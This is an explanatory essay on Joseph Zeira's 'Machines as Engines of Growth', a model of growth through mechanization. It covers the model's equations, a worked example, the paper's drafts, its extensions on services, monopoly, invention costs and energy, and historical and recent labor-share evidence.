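# Joseph Zeira's "Machines as Engines of Growth": The Model and Its Relation to Later Models of AI and Growth

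## What was the paper meant to explain?

Joseph Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* (2006) is a paper in economic growth theory, which tries to explain why output per person rises over long periods. Zeira argues that output per person has risen because people keep inventing machines, such as the steam engine, the car and the computer, that do jobs workers used to do. He calls these machines "servants". An economy has a limited number of workers but can keep building machines, so the number of servants per worker can grow without limit.

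Zeira's most cited article by far in EconPapers' catalogue of his publications is "Income Distribution and Macroeconomics" (1993), written with Oded Galor. His work on the replacement of workers by machines runs from a 1995 working paper to a 2024 article on automation and unemployment.

The paper starts from the growth of the last two centuries, when world output per person rose more than eightfold, and about twice as much in the richer countries. Eightfold growth in two hundred years takes only a little over 1 percent a year, but nothing comparable had happened before. Zeira follows the economic historian Angus Maddison in dating the start to around 1820. A theory of this growth therefore has to explain both why it has lasted so long and why it began so late.

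Zeira uses "machine" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean something that performs one whole step of production without a worker. He separates machines from tools and buildings, which workers used long before 1820. A weaver at a hand loom works with capital, but the job still needs the weaver. He thinks the definition covers more inventions than it seems to, because a better machine needs fewer people to operate it, and even consumer goods such as dishwashers, TV dinners and radios replace labor at home or elsewhere. That is a generous reading, since it is hard to identify what labor a vaccine replaces.

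### The theories it answers

The standard reason to doubt that more machines can mean endless growth comes from Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). In Solow's model an economy saves a constant fraction $s$ of its output and turns it into new capital, while its labor force grows at a constant rate $n$. Write $r$ for capital per worker and $F(r,1)$ for output per worker. Capital per worker then changes over time at the rate

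$$\dot r = sF(r,1) - nr.$$

The first term is new capital per worker. The second is the capital needed to equip new workers as well as existing ones. In the usual case, each extra unit of capital per worker adds less output than the one before (a second loom helps a weaver less than the first did). As $r$ rises, saving therefore grows more slowly than the need for equipment, and at some level of $r$ the two terms cancel. From then on, capital and output grow only as fast as the labor force, so output per worker stays constant. A country that saves more reaches a higher level of output per worker, but growth in output per worker still stops there. Lasting growth in output per worker has to come from better technology, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (2008), in the textbook chapter *The AK Model*, point out that the model treats the pace of technology as set by forces outside the economy.

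Solow knew of an exception, in which returns to capital fall forever but never far enough to stop growth. In his example, $sF(r,1) = nr + \sqrt{r}$, one more unit of capital adds more than $n/s$ to output, however much capital there is already. Solow wrote that such an economy "is so productive and saves so much" that output per head rises without limit. Zeira's model can end up in this case, and in much of his paper he tries to explain what would put a real economy there.

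Other economists had built a family of theories on the exception. AK models are named after the equation $Y = AK$, in which output $Y$ is proportional to capital $K$ and every unit of capital yields the same amount $A$. If a fraction $\delta$ of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate $sA - \delta$ forever, so a higher saving rate $s$ means permanently faster growth. In the early versions, as Aghion and Howitt explain, returns to capital don't fall because a firm that invests also adds to a stock of know-how that all firms share, which makes up for the falling return on its own equipment. The two effects have to balance exactly, because growth would die out if learning were slightly weaker and accelerate without bound if it were slightly stronger.

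Zeira concedes that his model closely resembles the AK models of Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli and of Sergio Rebelo, because the return to capital has a floor in all of them. But he claims two differences. AK models build the floor into the production function, whereas he derives it from the choices of producers who compare the costs of workers and machines. He still needs an assumption about how fast machine costs rise from one task to the next. He also says that high wages drive growth in his model, whereas profitability drives it in AK models.

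In the remaining rival models, growth comes from research. Paul Romer, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and Aghion and Howitt all published versions between 1990 and 1992. Firms in these models pay for research because a successful invention earns them a profit. Without that profit, nothing would be left for inventors, because under perfect competition and constant returns to scale, payments to workers and owners of capital use up all output. Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 economics prize for what the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), calls "the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction", in which new products replace old ones.

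Zeira objects that the research models do not explain how an idea raises productivity. "How can obscure scribbles of inventors increase productivity of millions of workers?" he asks. His answer is that the scribble is a design for a machine, the machine takes over a job, and the people who did that job move to producing something else. The objection is slightly unfair to Romer, whose inventors do design new kinds of capital goods, but those goods work alongside labor and do not replace it.

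In a research model, the cost of a new technology is the cost of discovering it, and a larger market spreads that cost over more users. Zeira's producers also have to buy the machine, and that expense does not fall when others buy one too. A design can therefore be free to everyone and still not be worth using if wages are low enough. The rest of his theory depends on this point.

### What the 1998 paper had already done

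Zeira had made the same point in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), seven years before the first draft of the new paper. He studied inventions that make a product require less labor but more capital, and asked which countries would adopt them.

Suppose a machine costs $10 a day and does the work of one person, who earns $11 a day in country A and $9 in country B. Producers in A buy the machine, while producers in B keep the worker, even though the same design is available in both countries. The displaced workers in A move to other jobs, output rises, and the wage climbs to $13. Producers in A then find it worth buying a more elaborate machine at $12 a day as well. The wage in B is still $9. Wages in A were about a fifth higher than in B and are now more than two fifths higher, and the gap may keep growing.

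The 1998 paper's two main results are that only countries with high productivity adopt such inventions, and that adoption then greatly magnifies the differences in productivity between countries. The working-paper version, *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth* (Zeira 1995), emphasizes that small differences in underlying conditions can produce large and persistent differences in output and growth.

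In *Automation and Unemployment*, Hideki Nakamura and Zeira (2018) credit Zeira's 1998 model with showing that mechanization raises the demand for labor in the tasks that machines do not yet do, because people there work with more capital. Wages rise as a result, which makes further machines worth buying. They also list two shortcomings. The model implies that total factor productivity does not grow and that the labor share goes to zero in the long run, and neither fits the record. The basic model of *Machines as Engines of Growth* also has the labor-share problem, and Zeira adds a service sector to deal with it.

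Zeira's 1998 paper already contained the loop between wages and machines, though the abstract of the 2005 paper presents it as that paper's mechanism. In 1998 he used the loop to compare countries. In 2005 he treated the whole world as a single closed economy and asked whether the loop could keep it growing with nothing else improving. Overall productivity, which Zeira takes to reflect geography, infrastructure and the like, is fixed in the model. Growth continues only if productivity is high enough relative to the cost of machines and people's impatience to consume.

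The other change is that machines are now invented within the model, whereas in the 1998 model new technology came from outside. Somebody invents a machine as soon as wages are high enough for producers to want it, and in the basic model inventing costs nothing. In his June 2005 draft of *Machines as Engines of Growth*, Zeira explains that he made this assumption to set the model fully apart from research-driven ones. He says there that growth is determined by the demand for inventions rather than their supply.

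This is a large simplification. It makes invention respond to wages, which the 1998 paper did not do, but it leaves out whether inventors can invent what producers want. Taken literally, it implies that the steam engine would have been invented in any century when wages were high enough.

### Forerunners

Zeira credits the idea of machines replacing workers to two works of the early 1960s, a chapter on growth theory by the economist David Champernowne (1963) and the historian H. J. Habakkuk's book *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962). He sets aside earlier work, including a 1960 paper by Solow, in which technical progress makes capital more effective but does not replace labor with it. He also mentions Paul Beaudry and Fabrice Collard, who used a similar idea in 2002 to study employment.

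Zeira's model takes its form from Champernowne's, which Nakamura and Zeira call the first "task-based" model. In such a model, final output requires many tasks, and either labor or a machine can do each one. Champernowne used his model to build the production function of a whole economy from choices made task by task.

The link to wages came from Habakkuk, who held that technology advanced faster in the United States than in Britain in the nineteenth century because American labor was scarce and expensive, which gave American manufacturers a stronger reason to replace it. A preliminary draft of Daron Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2008) explains why growth theorists had trouble with this claim. In the standard research-driven models, a larger labor force speeds up innovation, so scarcity should slow it down. Models that extend Solow's by building new technology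 into capital goods also predict that high wages discourage its adoption.

Acemoglu concludes that labor scarcity encourages innovation when new technology lowers what an additional worker adds to output, and discourages it when new technology raises that amount. The models in which he says the first case can arise include Champernowne's and Zeira's from 1998 and 2006, though he also finds opposing effects in them. This supports Zeira's decision to start from machines that take over tasks, which is one of the few assumptions in growth theory that allow high wages to cause mechanization.

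The idea that wages influence what people invent is older than either of the works Zeira names. Acemoglu traces it to *The Theory of Wages* (1932) by John Hicks, whom Zeira does not cite. Hicks argued that when one factor of production becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it.

### The versions

The earliest known version is the June 2005 draft, which Zeira prepared for a meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Its introduction describes the model as a combination of Solow's theory and the research-driven one. The draft has no section on what happens when invention costs money.

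That section is in place by Zeira's October 2005 seminar draft of *Machines as Engines of Growth*. It is relevant to the complaint about research models because it lets Zeira compare the cost of inventing a machine with the cost of the machine itself. A larger population spreads the cost of invention over more users, but each user still pays for the machine, so the advantage of size fades as population grows. The October introduction also includes the comparison with AK models, which in June appeared only in the body of the paper.

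The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists, issued the paper as Discussion Paper 5429 in December 2005, according to the EconPapers entry for Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* (2005). The abstract in that entry is identical to the October one. Zeira revised the text again in January 2006 and kept the section on costly invention. The January abstract also appears in the conference record of Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* (2006), which lists a 36-page paper for the June 2006 meeting of DEGIT, a conference series on growth and trade.

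Economists cite the paper under both years. One likely reason is a lag at the end of 2005. The IDEAS page *Joseph Zeira*, a second catalogue of his work, lists new-paper announcements on January 29, 2006 in the same two fields that EconPapers uses for the CEPR version.

Neither catalogue lists a journal version. Both link many of Zeira's other working papers to the articles they became, including the 1995 paper that appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1998, but for *Machines as Engines of Growth* they show only the CEPR and DEGIT entries. Catalogues can miss articles, so this does not quite prove that no journal published it.

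## How can replacing workers with machines keep an economy growing?

In Solow's model, growth stops because new capital keeps going to the same tasks, where each extra unit adds less than the last. In Zeira's model, producers can also use new capital for tasks that people have been doing. The return on capital then falls more slowly, and under certain conditions it stays high enough for people to keep saving. The January 2006 version states those conditions most fully.

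### The choice between workers and machines

The economy in Zeira's January version makes one final good, which people either consume or turn into capital. Making the good takes a very large number of tasks, which Zeira treats as points $i$ on a line from 0 to 1. If $x(i)$ is the amount of task $i$ that producers use, output $Y$ is given by

$$\log Y = \log a + \int_0^1 \log x(i)\,di,$$

where $a$ is the fixed productivity of the whole economy. This is a Cobb-Douglas production function in which every task has the same weight. Every task is needed, so more of one makes the others more valuable. Under competition, the price of a task equals what one more unit of it adds to output, which is $Y/x(i)$. Producers therefore spend equally on all tasks, and if the price of one doubles, they buy half as much of it.

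Doing one unit of task $i$ by hand takes $l(i)$ units of labor and $k(i)$ units of capital, in the form of tools and buildings. A machine produces the same unit with $m(i)$ units of capital and no labor. Both methods use up their capital within one period, so a period has to be long. Zeira at one point takes it to be thirty years.

Let $w$ be the wage and $R$ the gross return, meaning what a unit of capital earns in a period, including the capital itself. Producers mechanize task $i$ when the machine costs no more than the manual method:

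$$R\,m(i) \le R\,k(i) + w\,l(i), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m(i)-k(i)}{l(i)} \le \frac{w}{R}.$$

In the second form, the left side is the extra capital needed to save one unit of labor, and the right side is the amount of capital that one wage would rent. The wage and the rental price of capital therefore matter only through their ratio.

In the June 2005 draft, Zeira also assumed that the left side rises steadily from one task to the next. Machines then do every task from 0 up to a frontier $f$, and workers do the rest, so $f$ is the share of tasks that producers have mechanized. The January version drops this assumption because no result depends on it, but the assumption makes the model much easier to follow.

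### How machines and wages raise each other

Competition pushes the price of each task down to the cost of its cheaper method. The final good is the unit in which the model measures all prices, so making one unit of it must cost exactly 1. These two facts together give

$$\int_0^1 \log \min\{R\,m(i),\; R\,k(i)+w\,l(i)\}\,di = \log a.$$

This equation is the factor price frontier. It gives the pairs of wage and return that producers can afford to pay, and a higher wage always goes with a lower return. The steepness of the frontier at any point equals capital per worker, because if the return falls slightly, a producer saves that amount on every unit of capital, and competition passes the saving on to workers. An economy with more capital per worker therefore has a lower return and a higher wage.

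Suppose people save and the stock of capital grows. The return falls and the wage rises until $w/R$ is high enough to make the next machine worth buying. This starts the loop between wages and machines from Zeira's 1998 paper. Wages rise in the tasks left to workers because the final good needs every task, so producing more of the mechanized ones makes the others more valuable. In a talk, *Long-Term Investment and Technological Progress*, Zeira (2010) adds that workers become more productive by concentrating on fewer tasks.

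Mechanization also pushes wages down, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Nakamura and Zeira describe this effect in their later model, where wages are higher when more sectors still use labor, because each sector then has fewer workers. In the 2006 model, this effect would outweigh the upward pressure on wages if the amount of capital stayed the same. If producers mechanized slightly more tasks than was profitable, using only the capital they already had, total output would barely change, but workers would receive a smaller share of it, so the wage would fall.

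In Zeira's model, the wage rises because capital grows, and mechanization without extra capital would not raise it. Acemoglu (2024) proves in *Capital and Wages* that more capital never lowers wages if markets are competitive, production has constant returns to scale and technology stays the same. Technology changes in Zeira's model, but the conclusion still holds. Zeira proves that competitive producers choose the combination of methods that yields the most output from the available labor and capital. The economy therefore behaves as if it had a single production function with constant returns that already includes the switches from workers to machines. In the cases where Acemoglu finds that more capital lowers wages, a monopolist chooses the technology, and separate firms decide how much labor and capital to use with it.

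The feedback depends on saving. High wages make producers want more machines, but people have to give up consumption to build them, and they will do that only while the return is high enough.

### Why the return on capital has a floor

Zeira makes two assumptions about machine costs. The first is that $m(i)$ rises without limit as $i$ approaches 1, so some tasks are extremely expensive to mechanize. His examples are the jobs of a chief executive and an engineer. The second is that the average of the logarithms is nevertheless finite:

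$$\int_0^1 \log m(i)\,di = \log b < \infty.$$

The number $b$ is the geometric average of machine costs over all tasks.

Zeira presents the two assumptions together as the source of long-run growth, but they have different effects. The first ensures that some tasks are still done only by workers at any finite wage, so labor stays scarce and wages can keep rising. Without it, growth could still continue, but wages would eventually stop rising with output. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) finds this result for an economy where computers can do all work at finite cost.

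Growth itself depends on the second assumption. Producers always have the option of using a machine, so no task can cost more than $R\,m(i)$. Putting this upper limit into the factor price frontier for every task gives

$$\log a \le \int_0^1 \log\,[R\,m(i)]\,di = \log R + \log b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \ge \frac{a}{b}.$$

However much capital people accumulate, its gross return never falls below $a/b$. As wages rise toward infinity, machines take over nearly all tasks and the return approaches this floor. The floor is also the output one unit of capital would produce if machines did everything, so the economy increasingly resembles an AK model with $A = a/b$. If $\log b$ were infinite, the return would fall toward zero and growth would stop, as in the usual Solow model.

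The second assumption allows for some very expensive machines. The ordinary average of machine costs can be infinite while the geometric average is small, because producers use less of a task when it costs more. But if costs rise too steeply, as they would if $m(i)$ were $e^{1/(1-i)}$, then $\log b$ is infinite. The paper doesn't show how steeply the cost of real machines rises toward the hardest tasks.

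### When growth lasts

A lower bound on the return is not enough for long-run growth if people are too impatient to save at that return. In the June draft Zeira calls a finite $\log b$ sufficient for long-run growth, but in January he correctly calls it necessary.

The model's people live forever and value consumption $c$ by its logarithm. They discount each period's satisfaction by a factor $1/(1+\rho)$ relative to the period before, so a higher $\rho$ means more impatience. The best plan for them satisfies

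$$\frac{c_{t+1}}{c_t} = \frac{R_{t+1}}{1+\rho}.$$

If the gross return is $1+\rho$, the reward for waiting just makes up for impatience, and people keep their consumption constant. If the return is higher, they save more now and consume more later. Jones and Manuelli (1990) reason similarly in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth* that growth can continue forever only if something keeps the return above the level at which people choose constant consumption.

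In Zeira's model that something is the floor. Since the return approaches $a/b$, growth per period approaches

$$g = \frac{a}{b(1+\rho)} - 1,$$

provided this is positive, which means that $a$ must exceed $b(1+\rho)$. Consumption, capital and output then all grow at this rate in the long run, and people reinvest a share $1/(1+\rho)$ of output.

If $a$ is at or below $b(1+\rho)$, saving eventually brings the return down to $1+\rho$ and growth ends. In the middle range of $a$, producers mechanize some tasks and then stop, because the wage is too low to justify the next machine and nobody wants to save the capital that would raise it. If $a$ is very low, even the cheapest machine costs more than the labor it would save, and mechanization never starts. Zeira identifies this case with the world before the industrial revolution.

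The growth condition is the same as the one in Jones and Manuelli if all capital in their model is used up each period. Their formula also qualifies Zeira's remark that his results hold for any utility function, because the function's shape affects how fast an economy grows, though not whether it grows forever. People who dislike uneven consumption more strongly than logarithmic utility implies will save less at the same return, so the economy will grow more slowly.

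This also makes it harder to see what Zeira means when he says that wages drive growth in his model and profitability drives it in AK models. Wages decide which tasks producers mechanize, but the long-run growth rate depends only on the return to capital and on impatience, as in an AK model. The wage mechanism adds a reason for the return not to fall.

### A worked example

The following example is not Zeira's, though he does suggest $\rho = 3$ for a period of thirty years, which amounts to an impatience of about 4.7 percent a year. Suppose that manual work needs no capital, so $k(i) = 0$, and that one worker makes one unit of any task, so $l(i) = 1$. Let the machine for task $i$ cost

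$$m(i) = \frac{1}{1-i}.$$

The machine for the easiest task costs 1 unit of capital, the one halfway along costs 2, and the one 99% of the way along costs 100. The ordinary average of these costs is infinite, but the average of their logarithms is exactly 1, so $b = e$, or about 2.72.

Producers mechanize tasks up to the point where the machine costs as much as the worker, which gives $w/R = 1/(1-f)$. Putting this into the factor price frontier gives a simple formula for the return:

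$$R = a\,e^{-f}.$$

As machines go from doing nothing to doing everything, the return falls from $a$ to $a/e$. It never falls any further.

People stop adding capital when the return falls to $1+\rho = 4$. If $a$ is 4 or less, the return on even the first machine is too low, and people keep doing everything by hand. If $a = 8$, the return falls to 4 when $e^{-f}$ is one half, so mechanization stops at $f = \ln 2$, or about 69 percent of tasks. By then, output per worker has risen from 8 to about 42, and the wage from 8 to about 13. For growth to continue forever, $a/e$ must be greater than 4, which means $a$ must be above about 10.9.

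Output is very sensitive to $a$ even below this threshold. With $a = 10$, mechanization stops at about 92 percent of tasks and output per worker at about 570. A productivity advantage of one quarter over the economy with $a = 8$ therefore raises output per worker more than thirteenfold. Zeira used this same magnification in 1998 to explain gaps between countries. It would also make growth that ends hard to distinguish in practice from growth that doesn't, since an economy just below the threshold would grow enormously before it stopped.

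With $a = 20$ the economy is well above the threshold. The table shows its position as machines take over more tasks.

| Share of tasks mechanized | Gross return $R$ | Wage | Output per worker | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 50% | 12.1 | 24 | 49 | 50% |
| 90% | 8.1 | 81 | 813 | 10% |
| 99% | 7.4 | 743 | about 74,300 | 1% |

An economy that starts with no machines mechanizes more than half of its tasks in the first thirty years and about 89 percent within 120 years. Going from 90 to 99 percent takes about two more centuries. Growth is fastest at the start, when the return is highest, and slows toward 84 percent per period, or about 2 percent a year. That rate resembles the record of rich countries, but it is not evidence for the model, because $a$ can be chosen to produce any growth rate.

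The example also shows why mechanization has to continue. If the share of tasks done by machine stayed fixed at $f$, output would be proportional to $K^f L^{1-f}$, where $K$ is capital and $L$ is the number of workers. This is an ordinary Solow economy, in which the return to capital falls toward zero as capital accumulates. If inventors in the economy with $a = 20$ stopped for good once machines did half the tasks, people would keep building existing machines for a while, but the return would drop to 4 and output per worker would level off at about 147. When mechanization continues, the exponent $f$ rises toward 1, and at 1 output would be strictly proportional to capital. Zeira likewise says that the return to capital does not fall much because replacing workers requires a change of technology.

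Productivity $a$ stays at 20 throughout. Machines don't improve either, since a machine for a given task needs as much capital after three centuries as it did at the start. All the growth comes from building more machines and using them for more tasks.

Workers get a shrinking share of income. In this example their share is $1-f$, because producers spend equally on every task and pay wages only for the tasks that people still do. As $f$ approaches 1, this share falls toward zero. In the long run it shrinks by about a quarter every thirty years, and wages keep rising by only about 1 percent a year. Wages rise very little at first. While machines take over the first half of all tasks, output per worker more than doubles, but the wage rises by only about a fifth.

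How much wages grow with output depends on how quickly machine costs rise toward the hardest tasks. If the cost were $1/(1-i)^3$ instead, wages would grow about three quarters as fast as output in the long run, because the last tasks would be harder to automate. But $b$ would then be about 20, and growth would last only if $a$ were above 80. The labor share would still go to zero, as it does in Zeira's general model until he adds the service sector.

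## Do the paper's further conclusions hold?

### Services and the labor share

Zeira considers a labor share that shrinks to zero the only result of his model that conflicts with experience. He says labor has received about two thirds of income throughout the last two centuries of growth. He therefore adds a second consumption good, services, for which no machine exists, such as education, literature and personal services. A unit of services always takes one worker and a fixed amount of capital, and people spend a constant fraction $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of their consumption budget on services.

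As machines take over the rest of production, workers move into services until almost everybody works there. The quantity of services per person then stops growing, but their price rises with the wage. Since people keep spending the same fraction of their budget on services, wages grow as fast as consumption, and the labor share settles at

$$\frac{\alpha\rho}{1+\rho+\alpha\rho}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\rho = 3$ the share is 0.6, which Zeira considers close to the record.

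That figure depends heavily on how impatient people are. If they discount the future at 1 percent a year, instead of the 4.7 percent that $\rho = 3$ implies, $\rho$ is about 0.35 and the labor share falls to about 0.34. In the long run, workers earn their income by providing services, which people only consume, while new capital consists entirely of goods that machines make. More patient people invest more of their income, so a smaller share of it goes to workers.

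The formula is the fraction of consumption that people spend on services, multiplied by the fraction of income that they consume. Zeira's 0.6 is two thirds of 0.9, so it holds only if people invest just a tenth of total income. If they invested a fifth, roughly what the United States does, the labor share would be 0.53.

The extension also requires services to be impossible to mechanize, not just expensive to mechanize. If machines could do them, even at a very high cost, the labor share would again go to zero. Teaching and writing look much less likely to remain human work permanently than they did in 2006.

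The labor share, whose stability Zeira wanted to explain, is no longer stable in the United States. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It had been 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Rebecca Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The decline therefore started before Zeira wrote his first draft.

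Labor's share is even lower when measured as employee pay alone, which was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The country is on track for its first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Comparing this number with Zeira's two thirds would exaggerate the fall, because it leaves out everything self-employed people earn, although much of that income pays for their work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds an estimate for that work and leaves out government. Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei of the Boston Fed discuss these choices in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) and conclude that the decline since the pandemic appears whichever definition one uses.

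In Zeira's model, mechanization would lower the labor share, but so would higher profit margins. Garga and Olivei find that technology explains part of the recent fall across industries, and find less evidence that market power rose independently of technology. Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2022) study a longer period in *The Decline of the Labor Share* and identify automation as the main cause, with rising markups important in the last twenty years. They also find signs that adding capital without automation may have raised labor's share, which fits Zeira's distinction between equipping workers and replacing them. Zeira amended his basic model because its labor share falls, but this evidence makes the basic model look better on this point than it did in 2006, at least for one country over one generation.

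### Monopoly

Profit margins enter the model through what Zeira calls monopoly power. Suppose $N$ competing firms supply each task, and each chooses how much to sell while taking the others' sales as given. Buyers spend the same total on a task whatever its price, and under these conditions the firms keep a share $z = 1/N$ of revenue as profit. (In his June draft, Zeira gave the share as $2/N - 1/N^2$, which would be 36 percent for five firms instead of 20. The later formula is the correct one.)

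Workers and owners of capital then divide what remains, so $a(1-z)$ takes the place of $a$ in the factor price frontier. Growth lasts only if

$$\frac{a(1-z)}{b} > 1+\rho.$$

In the worked example, where $b$ is about 2.72 and $\rho$ is 3, an economy with $a = 12$ grows forever under competition, by about 10 percent every thirty years. With five firms in each task, $a(1-z)$ is 9.6, and the economy stops growing once machines do about 88 percent of tasks. Growth lasts only if each task has at least eleven firms.

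Zeira's explanation is that monopolists hold wages down, and low wages remove the reason to buy machines. He adds that AK models imply the opposite, because higher profitability speeds up growth in them. He treats this contrast as the clearest sign that his theory differs from those models.

The model does not support this explanation. Producers compare the wage with the return on capital, so monopoly could discourage machines in this way only by lowering the wage relative to the return. But a profit margin that is the same in every task lowers both by the same proportion. With a given number of workers and stock of capital, the ratio $w/R$ is unchanged, so producers use the same machines and total output is the same as under competition.

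The reward for saving changes, and that reward sets the pace of long-run growth. The lower bound on $R$ falls from $a/b$ to $a(1-z)/b$, so savers stop adding capital earlier, and wages stop rising because capital stops growing.

Monopoly also slows growth in an AK model if firms keep a share $z$ of output before they pay for capital, because savers then earn $A(1-z)$ instead of $A$. Monopoly can raise growth in an AK model if profits come out of wages and go to people in proportion to the capital they invest. If profits in Zeira's model went to investors in this way, the floor would return to $a/b$ and monopoly would not affect long-run growth, because there would eventually be almost no wages left to take from. The disagreement with AK models is therefore about who receives the profits. Zeira's conclusion that monopoly slows growth holds, given his assumption that profits are not a reward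 for saving.

### The cost of invention

Invention is free in the basic model, and dropping that assumption brings it closer to the research-driven theories. Zeira sets the cost of inventing any machine at $d$ times output per person. A patent lasts for one period, and competition among inventors holds the fee to what is needed to recover the cost. During that first period, a machine costs its users more than $m(i)$, by the factor

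$$\frac{(1+g)L}{(1+g)L - dR},$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and $L$ the population. In the long run, saving brings $R/(1+g)$ to $1+\rho$, so the factor simplifies to $L/(L - d(1+\rho))$.

In this model, population size matters a great deal to a small, isolated society but hardly at all to a large one. With $\rho = 3$, a population below $4d$ could never recover the cost of inventing anything. A population of $8d$ pays double for a new machine, one of $40d$ pays 11 percent extra, and one of $400d$ pays 1 percent extra. Any further increase in population could save buyers at most that last 1 percent, because each of them still needs $m(i)$ units of capital.

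In early models of research-driven growth, a larger population permanently raises the growth rate, but Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that growth in rich countries had not sped up as their research effort expanded. Zeira's version avoids this problem because patents expire and newly invented machines become an ever smaller fraction of all machines in use. As a result, where growth lasts, its long-run rate does not depend on population.

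Much of this follows from the assumption that $d$ is the same for every machine, so that a machine that replaces an engineer costs no more to invent than one that replaces a weaver, although it may cost far more to build. If the hardest tasks also took the most research, patent fees would keep growing along with machine costs, and a larger population could continue to help.

### Energy and regions

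Machines replace human muscle with coal or oil, and Zeira briefly adds the cost of energy to the cost of each machine. If every unit of capital in machines needs energy worth $u$ per period, the floor under the return falls from $a/b$ to $a/b - u$. In the example with $a = 20$, the floor is about 7.4 and people stop saving when the return falls to 4, so an energy cost of 3.4 would end growth. Zeira concludes that the planet's energy supply ultimately limits growth, though he allows that people may find new ways to use solar power.

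Zeira also uses the model to explain why some regions pulled so far ahead of others. His 1998 paper had already shown that only productive countries adopt labor-saving machines, and he adds invention and a world capital market. If region A is productive enough for lasting growth and region B is not, machines keep spreading in A, while wages and output per person in B stop growing. Expensive machines can have the same effect as low productivity, for example in a country that has to import them.

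Zeira's figures come from Angus Maddison. In 1500, income per person was 704 in Western Europe, Japan, and Western Europe's offshoots such as the United States, against 535 in the rest of the world. By 1820 the first group had reached 1,130 and the second only 573. The first group's lead had grown from about a third to almost 100 percent before most industrialization took place.

With a shared capital market, the model predicts a much worse outcome for less productive regions than this record shows. Suppose A has $a = 20$ and B has $a = 12$. On its own, B would grow forever. But savers in B can earn at least 7.4 by lending to A, so they will not finance machines at home that return less, and producers in B stop after mechanizing about 49 percent of tasks. Taken literally, the model implies that any region even slightly less productive than the leader eventually stops growing. This is hard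 to reconcile with the many countries that have grown alongside or faster than the leaders, most recently China and India.

Zeira concedes a different flaw. Everyone faces the same interest rate, so consumption grows equally fast in both regions. People in the stagnant region must therefore start with very low consumption and live increasingly on income from abroad. He suggests that a model of successive generations who leave bequests could avoid this.

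### What could have started the Industrial Revolution

If an economy can remain without machines indefinitely, something has to change before it adopts them. Zeira proposes two events that would have made labor more expensive. The discovery of America could have raised productivity $a$ by improving seafaring, bringing new crops and animals to Europe and opening new land. The decline of feudalism could have reduced monopoly power. He traces that decline from Cromwell's revolution in England through the spread of Protestantism to the French Revolution and the Napoleonic wars. He calls both ideas "very preliminary" and says that his paper cannot seriously assess them.

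Zeira's evidence for the American explanation is the 60 percent rise in income between 1500 and 1820. In the worked example, output per worker before the first machine equals $a$, so a 60 percent rise in income means a 60 percent rise in $a$. An economy with no machines has an $a$ of at most 4, so the rise would take it to at most 6.4. At 6.4, producers would mechanize about 47 percent of tasks, which would slightly more than double output per worker, and then stop. Lasting growth needs an $a$ of 10.9. For a 60 percent rise to be enough, the average machine would have to cost less than 1.6 times as much as the cheapest one, which seems implausible if some jobs are as hard to mechanize as Zeira says. But Europe already had water mills and windmills in 1500, so it may have started from the middle range, where machines do some tasks and growth has stalled.

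The timing is a problem for the feudal explanation, because serfdom had largely disappeared in England by about 1500, long before the first factories. Zeira's account fits better if feudalism means the privileges of guilds and chartered companies, which lasted longer. Even then, his equations describe sellers who take a share of revenue, whereas a guild could forbid a machine outright.

British incomes after mechanization began only partly fit the model. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen shows that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew, and that wages rose in line with productivity only afterwards. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) also emphasize that wages caught up with productivity only in the long run. Wages in the worked example similarly rise very little at first. But Allen also finds that the profit rate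 doubled during the pause, whereas in Zeira's model the return on capital falls as machines spread, unless productivity is rising at the same time. The pause also fits poorly with the loop between wages and machines, because mechanization in Britain continued for decades while wages rose little.

### Does expensive labor bring machines?

The end of the bracero program gives a cleaner test of how labor costs affect the use of machines. The program brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work until the US government ended it in December 1964, hoping to raise American farm wages. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel study the exclusion of almost half a million of these workers by comparing states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had employed few or none.

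Farm wages did not rise measurably faster in the states that lost the most workers. Farmers there switched to labor-saving machines where they could and grew less of some crops that still needed a lot of hand labor. In California, growers of canning tomatoes switched from picking almost entirely by hand to almost entirely by machine in about five years.

This supports Zeira's claim that producers adopt machines when labor becomes harder to get. The lack of a rise in wages is consistent with that claim, because when a machine is already almost worth buying, a small increase in labor costs is enough to make producers switch, and the switch then keeps wages from rising further. But engineers had developed the tomato harvester before the program ended. The episode is therefore evidence that scarce labor leads farmers to adopt existing designs, but not that it leads to new ones, which Zeira also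 assumes.

Evidence from Britain during the Industrial Revolution goes a little further. In *Fighting for Growth*, Hans-Joachim Voth, Bruno Caprettini and Alex Trew (2022) study the wars against France, when the armed forces took many men out of the labor market. Places that lost more men adopted more labor-saving machines. Recruitment might have been heavier in places that differed in other ways, so they focus on the navy and use how easily warships could reach each stretch of coast to isolate the effect of losing workers. The losses were only weakly connected with the adoption of technologies that did not save labor, as one would expect if labor scarcity was the cause. Machines also spread more where skilled workers were plentiful, a condition that Zeira's model leaves out.

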